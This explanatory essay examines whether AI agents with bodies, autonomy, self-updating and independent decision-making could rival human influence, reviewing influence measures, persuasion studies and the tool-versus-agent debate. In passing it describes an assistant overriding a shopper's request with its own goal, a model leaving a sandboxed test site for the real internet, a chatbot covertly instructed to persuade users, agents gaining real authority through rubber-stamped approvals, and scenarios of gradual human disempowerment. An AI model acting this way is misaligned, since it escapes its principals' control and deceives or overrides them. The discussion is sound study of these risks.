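# How embodiment, autonomy, self-updating and independent decision-making could raise AI agents' influence to rival or exceed that of humans

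## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, through software tools or machines, without instructions for each step. The AI programs that most people used first, such as the original ChatGPT of 2022, produced text and left the reader to act on it. Agents carry out tasks themselves, such as ordering groceries, editing the code of working software, moving money and, in some cases, steering robots. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) claims that agents that gain bodies, autonomy, the ability to update themselves and the power to decide independently will influence the world as much as humans do, or more.

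### What an agent consists of

Researchers still disagree about what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition and noted that the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compared seven definitions published since 1995 and found that all of them included autonomy, an effect on the surroundings and the pursuit of goals. A shopping assistant that can search for a product and place the order would count as an agent under nearly any of these definitions.

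An AI agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only turn input text into output text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model from the finished system. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. The software around an agent's model is called a scaffold, and it gives the model memory, tools and a loop in which to act. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) groups the scaffold's functions into planning, memory and tool use.

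An order for headphones uses all of these. The scaffold passes the request to the model, along with stored notes on what the shopper bought before. The model splits the job into smaller tasks and outputs a line of text that the scaffold treats as a search command. The scaffold runs the search and returns the results, and the model outputs the next command, such as opening a page, comparing two products or checking the delivery date. The loop repeats until the model outputs that the job is finished. The assistant acts only through tools, so what it can do depends heavily on which ones it has. For example, a model that can only fill a cart can spend money once it is connected to a payment system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can yield very different agents, depending on its tools and environment.

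The last part is a person, the principal. Economists and lawyers have long used the word "agent" for someone who acts on behalf of a principal, and Kolt applies both terms to AI. In the example, the shopper is the principal. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent can also take requests from another agent. The shopping assistant might pass the question of which headphones suit someone with glasses to a more specialised program, and both would still be acting for the shopper.

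An assistant that only recommends products is an advisory tool, because nothing happens until a person acts on its recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation for headphones, but if the assistant places a bad order, the purchase has already gone through.

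### Where the claim stands in the paper

Yang and Zhai, both at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, set out ten principles about how AI agents make decisions, deal with people and take part in the economy. They make the claim about influence after the principles, in answering the question "Will AI agents destroy human civilization?" Their answer draws on Principles IV, V, VI, VIII, IX and X. Principle II, on agents that set their own sub-objectives and update their own parameters, and Principle III, on whose ends agents serve, also matter for understanding it.

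The claim is conditional. It attributes great influence to agents that have a body, autonomy, self-updating and independent decision-making, but does not attribute such influence to the agents of 2025. It is also about influence, while the question is about destruction, which is only one thing an influential agent could cause. For example, an agent that ran a country's hospitals well would also have enormous influence.

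### The four conditions

Embodiment is direct control of machines that sense and move physical things. The shopping assistant has no such control. It can start a delivery, but a warehouse crew and a driver move the box.

Autonomy is the ability to complete a task without step-by-step direction. An assistant that turns one sentence from a shopper into a finished order is autonomous, at least for shopping.

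Self-updating is a lasting change that AI, rather than a human engineer, makes to an agent's memory, software or model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's outputs). The change can be small, as when an assistant records that a returned pair of shoes was too narrow and looks for a wider fit next time, or large, as it would be if an assistant retrained its own model.

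Independent decision-making means choosing goals, or deciding which methods are acceptable, when no principal has made or approved the decision. If the shopper asks for headphones and the assistant buys nothing because it concludes that the household ought to save its money, it has adopted a goal that nobody gave it.

A system can be an agent without having most of these four properties. Lassiter and Bent grade agents on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Autonomy is one of the five, and self-updating is an extreme form of learning. Embodiment is a special case of interacting with an environment, since most current agents interact with web pages and files. Yang and Zhai's discussion of embodiment includes a fleet of drones, so the body need not look like a person's. Independent decision-making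 goes further than goal-directed behaviour, because an agent can persistently pursue a goal that somebody else chose.

Autonomy is easily confused with independent decision-making. Kolt discusses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An agent that could do this with no further help would be highly autonomous. But Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform, when it must come back for consent, and whether it can hand part of the work to other agents, human or AI. If the user has settled these points, the agent is carrying out a plan within known limits, however little supervision it needs, but if the agent settles them without anyone's approval, it has made an independent decision about means.

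### Being able to act alone and being allowed to

The word "autonomy" also covers both what an agent can do on its own and what it may do on its own, which can differ in practice. Under Principle IV, Yang and Zhai call the first autonomy "as a capability" and the second autonomy "as a right". A plainer word for the right is authority, meaning the permission and access that let an agent act without approval. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, find the same split in any large organisation, where an employee may be fully capable of doing a job and still have to ask before doing it. Feng and colleagues call an agent's autonomy a design decision. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

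Retail shows how people can pass authority to AI agents. Amazon says its assistant, Rufus, puts items into a cart, which the shopper reviews before checking out. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* describes an option in which the shopper names a price and ticks a box labelled "Auto Buy". Rufus then completes the purchase when the price falls to that level, and the shopper has 24 hours to cancel. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports both arrangements in Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa+.

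An agent needs hardly any intelligence to wait for a pair of dumbbells to drop to $25. Ticking the box adds little besides authority, which the user gives in advance and for one narrow purpose. This fits Zheng and colleagues' observation that a highly capable system may get little freedom, while a less capable one may get more if its scope is narrow.

More than one party can have a say in what an agent may do. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify opened the checkout of its online stores to agents that work inside a shopper's browser. These agents could already search a store and fill a cart, and now they can also change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. Merchants did not have to turn anything on, and the documentation describes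 no way to turn it off. Placing an order this way therefore requires the shopper's consent but not the merchant's. Shopify keeps a similar check on a separate route for agents whose users have signed in, where the buyer confirms the total and picks a payment method, and the agent does the rest.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI agents will come to meet each of the four conditions: embodiment, autonomy, self-updating and independent decision-making.
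2. Meeting each condition raises an agent's influence.
3. Together, the four conditions bring that influence level with humans' influence or above it.
4. Competition makes it unlikely that people will hold back from building such agents or from letting them act.

The conclusion is that AI agents will have an influence on the world that rivals or exceeds that of humans.

Premise 1 combines several forecasts. Autonomy alone involves two, because agents will act on their own in the world only if engineers make them able to and people give them the authority. A forecast about robots needs quite different evidence from a forecast about software that rewrites itself, and one could come true decades before the other.

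Premise 2 is that each of the four conditions, taken separately, increases an agent's influence. For example, an assistant that places orders has more effect on what arrives at the door than one that only makes suggestions, which the shopper may never read. The premise extends this pattern to embodiment, self-updating and independent decision-making. It doesn't specify how large the increases are, and together they could still leave agents with much less influence than people have. The argument therefore also needs premise 3, which is that agents meeting all four conditions have influence that rivals or exceeds that of humans. This makes the four conditions jointly sufficient but leaves open whether fewer would be enough.

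Without premise 4, critics could easily reply that people can decline to build agents of this kind, or build them and restrict what they do. Yang and Zhai discuss restraint and competition in their answer about civilisation and again under Principle X. In the shopping case, a retailer that limits its assistant to recommendations might lose customers to a rival whose assistant does the whole errand, and lift the limit after a few bad quarters. Premise 4 therefore supports premise 1, because if premise 4 were false, premises 2 and 3 could still be true of agents that nobody chose to make.

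### What the claim leaves open

Under Principle III, Yang and Zhai expect most agents to remain human proxies, doing what people want done. They think survival-driven designs, in which the agent works for its own continuation, are "unlikely to predominate". On this view, the typical future agent looks more like the shopping assistant than the machines of science fiction, and any great influence it has will come mostly from work that somebody asked it to do.

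When an assistant buys headphones for a shopper, it can be hard to say whose influence led to the sale. The shopper wanted headphones, but the assistant may have picked the brand and the seller. One could credit the sale to either or split the credit between them, but the paper gives no rule for doing so because it never defines influence.

The scale of the comparison is also unspecified. One assistant that shops for one household has almost no effect on the market for headphones. If the same model placed orders for fifty million households, its habits could determine which manufacturers stay in business, although no single order would matter much. "Humans" is also imprecise, since it might mean a typical adult, a head of government, or everyone alive taken together. An agent could exceed the influence of a typical adult long before it approached that of humanity as a whole.

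## What influence on the world means and how it can be measured

Yang and Zhai don't define influence, so anyone who wants to test their claim has to supply a definition. The most workable one is counterfactual: an agent's influence is the difference between what happens and what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. For example, an assistant that orders headphones has no influence on which pair arrives if the shopper would have ended up with the same pair whatever it did. Its influence on the sale is large if it could as easily have picked another brand and the shopper would have kept that one too.

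Philosophers have studied such comparisons for decades, mostly while trying to define causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives David Lewis's 2000 definition, under which one event influences another if a range of small changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second happened. In one of Lewis's examples, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Because soldiers obey the higher rank, a different order from the major would have changed what they did, but a different order from the sergeant would not have.

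Lewis's definition suits AI agents because it considers what would happen if someone acted differently, not if they were absent. Suppose a firm keeps an identical copy of its trading agent on standby. Removing the agent would make no difference, because the copy would make the same trades. But if the agent had traded differently, prices would have moved differently. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case in which two assassins target a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. The assassin who fired caused the death, even though the dictator would have died anyway because the other would have fired.

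The definition needs a limit on which alternatives count. A self-driving taxi is physically able to drive into a crowd, and comparing every uneventful ride with that alternative would credit each one with saving a dozen lives. Lewis allowed only "not-too-distant" changes, which requires a way to measure distance. For an AI agent, a reasonable limit is the options it might really have taken, given its training and instructions.

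Whether an action makes a difference also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the same cake. Similarly, an assistant's order makes a difference compared with no order, but not compared with the shopper placing the same order by hand.

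### Capability, power and authority

An assistant that can place orders and has the authority to spend up to $200 has the power to make a purchase, even in a month when it buys nothing. It has influence when its choices change what the household ends up with. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* likewise separates having power from using it.

An agent's authority, power and influence do not always go together. Amazon's Rufus has authority when it buys a pair of dumbbells for a shopper, but hardly any influence, because the shopper has already chosen the product and set the price. An agent that breaks into a computer system has power without authority. Unused power can also have effects if others expect it to be used, as when a supplier cuts prices because a purchasing agent could switch to a competitor.

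Yang and Zhai's forecast is about influence, but the best-developed measures mostly capture power, which is easier to assess in advance.

### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a rough scale of efficacy, their term for an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. Efficacy depends on how much control the agent has within that environment and how much the environment matters for human life.

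One scale divides an agent's control over its environment into four levels. At the lowest level, the agent can only observe. A constrained agent can make minor changes, usually local and temporary. An agent with intermediate impact can make substantial, lasting changes, and one with comprehensive impact has close to full control of the environment.

They also distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment, such as a computer game, has firm boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects without human help, and some results may be irreversible. Combining the levels with the environments gives scores from E.0 to E.5.

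| Environment | Can only observe | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, the program that beat expert human players at Go, a score of E.1 because it could affect nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because it could change what people thought and decided but couldn't act online by itself. A Waymo self-driving car gets E.4, since its movements have real and often irreversible consequences for passengers and other traffic. AlphaGo's low score shows that a highly capable system may have little influence if it can act only within a board game.

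Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these scores as heuristics for assessing agents in advance. They expect that some uses may require weighting the three environments differently, and suggest adding dimensions such as speed, scale and reversibility. An agent's score can also change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches E.3 when it has tools, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect efficacy to jump when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

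The matrix's most serious omission for Yang and Zhai's claim is scale, because the claim compares AI agents with humans in general. No axis distinguishes one Waymo car from a national fleet. The three environments also fit software agents awkwardly. An assistant that transfers money between bank accounts doesn't operate in a simulation, need anyone to interpret its output or handle physical objects. Finally, the scores are only ranks. E.4 is not necessarily twice E.2, so the matrix can't show how close one party's influence comes to another's.

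### Empowerment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment could measure an agent's control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) argue in *Empowerment* that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account all give the organism more options. Counting possible actions wouldn't measure this, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results.

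Their solution treats the link between an agent's actions and the later state of its surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The calculation has four steps.

1. List the actions open to the agent, or the sequences of actions, along with the probability of each state that could follow.
2. Assign each action a probability of being the one the agent chooses.
3. Work out the mutual information between action and result, which is how much an observer who saw only the result would learn, on average, about which action the agent took.
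4. Repeat this for every possible assignment of probabilities in step 2 and keep the highest value, which is the agent's empowerment.

In symbols, with *a* for an action and *s* for a resulting state:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all choices of p(a)

Here p(s|a) is the probability of state s after action a, and p(s) is its overall probability across all the actions. If every action has the same result, the two are equal, so the logarithm and empowerment are both zero. If *N* actions each lead to a different result, empowerment is log *N*. Empowerment is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

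Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use an agent with 100 actions to show why step 4 matters. Picture the actions as buttons. Ninety-nine of them lead to state 1, and the last leads to state 2. If the agent presses buttons at random, state 2 comes up once in a hundred times. Since each button has a certain result, the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the result:

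−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

Jung and colleagues give this as about 0.05, which is close to zero, as if the agent had almost no control. If the agent instead presses the last button half the time and divides the other half among the remaining 99, each state has a probability of one half, and the mutual information rises to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. This is the maximum, so the agent's empowerment is 0.69. Raising *e* to the power of each figure converts it into an effective number of outcomes. Random pressing gives 1.06, and the maximum gives 2, which is the number of outcomes the agent can choose between.

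Extra options raise an agent's empowerment. Jung and colleagues also simulated a taxi on a five-by-five grid and computed its empowerment over three moves. In the positions they plotted, it ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or about 5 to 16 effective outcomes. It was generally low in the corners, where the taxi had few ways to go, and rose near a waiting passenger, whom the taxi could pick up.

Empowerment has gaps as a measure of influence on the world. It is calculated for the best case over everything the agent could do, so the agent with 100 buttons has an empowerment of 0.69 nats even if it never presses the last one. It also ignores how much a result matters, so the figure would be the same whether the last button switched on a lamp or opened a dam. The original version counts only results that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues mention a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient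 is able to make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. By the same rule, if an agent's trades ruined a pension fund it had no data on, the ruin would not count toward the agent's empowerment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version runs from 0 to 1. The original has no such limit, so converting it to their scale would require dividing by a maximum, which they don't specify.

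### Empowerment in language model agents

Listing every state is feasible on a small grid but not on the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) therefore introduces EELMA, an estimator that learns from records of what an agent did and what it observed afterwards. EELMA turns the text into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation have similar lists, and then estimates how much knowing the agent's action helps to predict a later observation.

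Song and colleagues also changed the quantity to "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour, averaged over the situations it meets, with no search for a maximum. This measure is closer to influence because it depends on what the agent does as well as what it could do. Oddly, an agent that always took the same action in a given situation would score zero, however large the effects, because its action would carry no information.

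They first tried EELMA on a grid maze and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The estimates ranked situations much as the direct calculation did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers changed the scaffold so that it no longer told the model to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the maze and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

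The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of sandboxed websites, and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. On three of WebArena's four sites, models with higher effective empowerment also earned higher rewards, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such relation, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. When each benchmark's results were pooled, the correlation was 0.39 for WebArena and 0.71 for τ-bench. The models, such as GPT-4o and o3, are now old, but the tests were mainly meant to evaluate the measure.

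A login test comes closest to the idea of gaining power. Song and colleagues turned off automatic sign-in on a shop's administration site and put the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. EELMA's estimate of mutual information averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for invalid ones (the estimate can be negative, though true mutual information can't). Neither step earned any reward, so EELMA detected a gain in access that a count of completed tasks would have missed. Song and colleagues suggest using it to monitor for such gains, which also concern theorists of power-seeking.

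High scores could also be misleading. On the Reddit tasks, the model Qwen left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, and the variety of pages it found there inflated its score. In τ-bench's retail tasks, which all the models nearly always failed, smaller models invented invalid commands and scored higher because they got many different error messages.

Song and colleagues also note that empowerment leaves out indirect influence on what others believe, decide and do. This limit is more serious for testing Yang and Zhai's claim. A chatbot that persuaded a minister to adopt a new policy might score very low, although studies of persuasion can measure some of that effect.

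### Whose influence is it?

Indirect influence also raises a problem that a better estimator wouldn't solve. For example, an official might have to approve every road repair in a city. If an AI agent sent 100 proposals, and the official approved 98 unread and rejected the other two after reading them, the records would still show that the official made 100 decisions.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In their model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options will rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate also gains real authority when the boss has too much work or too little time. An AI agent that writes proposals faster than anyone can read them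 creates this overload by itself.

The model also shows what the boss stands to lose. Let *E* be the probability that the boss learns enough to choose, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. *B* is the value to the boss of the boss's own favourite project, and α is the fraction of *B* that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, the boss can expect:

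E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

For the official, *E* is about 0.02. If the agent always knows its options, *e* is 1, and the agent has real authority over 98% of the proposals, whatever the value of α. The official gets the full *B* if α is 1, as if they had read everything, but only 0.51*B* if α is 0.5.

The agent also has influence over the 98 approvals under the counterfactual test. If it had proposed a different street, a crew would have repaired that street. The official has influence too, because no crew would have come without the signature. The same repair can depend entirely on each of them, so their shares don't add up to 100%. It would therefore be a mistake to give the agent 98% of the influence and the official 2%.

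The agent's influence depends largely on whether it faithfully serves the official. If it does, an official who cared more about cycle lanes would have received proposals for cycle lanes and got them built without reading a page. The official's wishes then steer the outcome, and the agent influences whatever those wishes leave open, such as which street comes first. If the agent is unfaithful, the same streets get repaired whatever the official wants. Since Yang and Zhai expect most agents to be proxies, much of the influence they forecast would still follow human aims. They also argue that people who hand a decision to an agent implicitly accept accountability for it, as the owner of a self-driving car does. The official would therefore be accountable for 98 decisions that the agent, in effect, made.

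The approval records would look the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor could change the official's instructions and check whether the proposals change to match. The auditor could also add a few bad proposals and see whether the official still catches any.

Approval rates this high already occur. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic thinks most of these requests are for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading. Careful reviewers of good proposals can have the same approval rate as careless reviewers of bad ones.

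### Three readings of "rival human influence"

Yang and Zhai's comparison could be read as between one agent and one person. A fair test would give both the same job and the same authority, then measure how much the results depend on each one's choices. Some agents probably pass this test already in narrow roles. A Waymo car, for instance, must affect its passengers and the surrounding traffic about as much as a taxi driver would. That tells us little about how agents compare with heads of government, whose influence comes largely from their office. There is also evidence from how AI assistants affect their users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values. Users appeared to follow these scripts word for word.

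We could also compare all the agents with all the people in one domain, such as software or share trading. Yang and Zhai would measure the proportion of essential tasks, including final decisions, that AI handles. Counting tasks is a start, but it misses how people treat the agents' work. The road-repair agent wrote every proposal, and its influence still depended on what the official did with them. It would help to know how often people change or reject agents' decisions. Model updates could be even more informative. If a new version of a popular model changed what a whole industry bought or built, while its customers' aims stayed the same, the model's own tendencies must have made a difference. Such effects could be large because copies of one model tend to favour the same choices, while the differences among a million people partly cancel out.

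In the broadest sense, rivalling human influence means rivalling humanity as a whole in setting the long-run course of events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are still numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. It proposes a scale of human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong effective influence). Permanent disempowerment requires both a low score and the lack of any realistic way for people to regain their influence. Ordinary delegation doesn't qualify, because people who delegate can usually still change the goals and the rules. The paper notes that such an assessment involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented.

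Nobody yet has a good way to measure influence on the world. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could lose influence without a sudden takeover, still lacks a clear formal framework. Its list of open problems includes distinguishing helpful assistance from the displacement of human influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically weakened. One option is to measure human power directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats this power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, but it doesn't examine people's power over one another, which makes up most of politics.

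The best evidence about influence in the broadest sense would probably be how often governments, companies or the public take important decisions back from AI systems, and how hard it is for them to do so. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, describes one in which AI systems come to run society and people never challenge them. Frequent, easy reversals would be evidence against such a scenario. If reversals became rarer and harder even where people still wanted them, that would be evidence for it, including in places where human officials still signed every decision.

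## Advisory tools and the pressure to let them act

An advisory tool meets none of the four conditions and affects the world only through people who act on its answers. Its influence therefore depends on how many people consult it, how much its answers change what they think or do, and how long the change lasts.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Alphabet put the year's gain at 350 million in October. The totals cover different periods and presumably overlap, so they should not be added together. Some of this use goes beyond advice, since ChatGPT can now carry out certain tasks itself.

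### Out-arguing the experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much one conversation can change a person's mind. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then paired them at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated their agreement again.

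| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In a second round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

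The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters had taken 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, this number strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims counted about as much as true ones. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it could deliver.

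The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

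### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot, which few people do by choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group kept the normal chatbot. For the second, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The third group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

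The researchers treated one survey item, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A more sensitive three-question index detected a covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

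Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, four in ten of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

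But the arguments also did little to the people they reached. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those whom the arguments reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The open conversation's effect was still about five times as large. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of roughly two in the tenfold difference, and the rest comes from what happened once people encountered an argument. A covert conversation contained a median of 54 words about basic income, usually in an exchange about something else, while the open one contained 212. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. After several months,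 the 21-point effect might well have shrunk to a few points.

A side experiment supports this reading. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a similar instruction to present social media favourably, but paid users to discuss social media with it. Users' opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A discreet instruction can evidently work if the user is already talking about the subject.

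A company could have its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but it would risk losing customers. Even with the restrained version, users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. An advisory tool's power to persuade is limited by what its users want to talk about and by their freedom to stop using it. Velez and colleagues add that an effect as small as the one they found could still matter in a close election.

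In both studies, people decided which side the AI would argue. Under the counterfactual test, much of the influence therefore belonged to whoever wrote the instructions, since the opposite instruction would have pushed opinion the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues expect something similar outside the laboratory, where the companies that build the most persuasive models could sway a contest by choosing which positions those models argue for.

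### Taking advice without checking it

Chatbots get few chances to influence users on politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude. But a user who asks which laptop to buy or how to answer a difficult email is inviting the chatbot to influence a decision, and usually intends to act on the reply.

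In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested how readily people accept such replies. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an AI assistant that they had secretly set to get some of the puzzles wrong. Participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, when the assistant was right, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without one, and when it was wrong, their accuracy was 15 points lower. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle didn't eliminate the pattern.

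People may check more carefully when their own money or health is at stake than when they are solving a puzzle, but trying to check may not be enough. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

AI can also shape what people know before they ask for advice. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. Yang and Zhai expect AI tutors to affect pupils' values as well as their knowledge. Nobody has yet measured these effects as carefully as Hackenburg and Velez measured persuasion.

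An advisory tool can have a great deal of influence, particularly over decisions that people bring to it, but a person still has to carry out each decision. Some researchers have seen this as a reason to build AI as an advisory tool, and others as a reason to expect that the arrangement won't last.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AI systems into four types in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals in the world. A tool is software, such as a calculator or a route planner, that doesn't pursue goals. In the shopping example, an oracle would recommend which headphones to buy, a genie would buy them when told to, and a sovereign would manage the household's spending for years. "Advisory tool" covers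 oracles and any tool whose output is advice.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made the case for tools two years earlier in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He criticised a research organisation that expected advanced AI to be an agent and therefore very dangerous unless its goals were exactly right. His counterexample was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. In his account, both kinds of system calculate which action would best achieve some result, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If the tool has misunderstood what the user wants, the user can see this and do something else.

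Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012) that complicated plans are hard to explain. A driver can judge a route at a glance because everyone agrees on what makes a route good. A plan for curing a disease might have thousands of consequences, and the system would have to select the few worth mentioning, which already requires a good grasp of what people care about. Bostrom added that a tool that could replace a superintelligent agent might need very powerful internal searches for solutions, which could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody had planned. In that case, he thought, it would be better to design the system as an agent from the start.

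Later events support Karnofsky on one important point, since companies built general-purpose systems that mostly give advice and more than a billion people found them useful. Yudkowsky's concern has also come true in a modest form. Karnofsky's safeguard depends on users reading the explanation and noticing what is wrong with it, but Shaw and Nave's participants often missed errors in puzzles only a few lines long. Bostrom's worry concerns systems much more capable than the chatbots in these studies, so the studies can't settle it. The idea of a powerful AI that only explains and predicts still has supporters, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who calls his version "Scientist AI".

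### The economic argument for delegation

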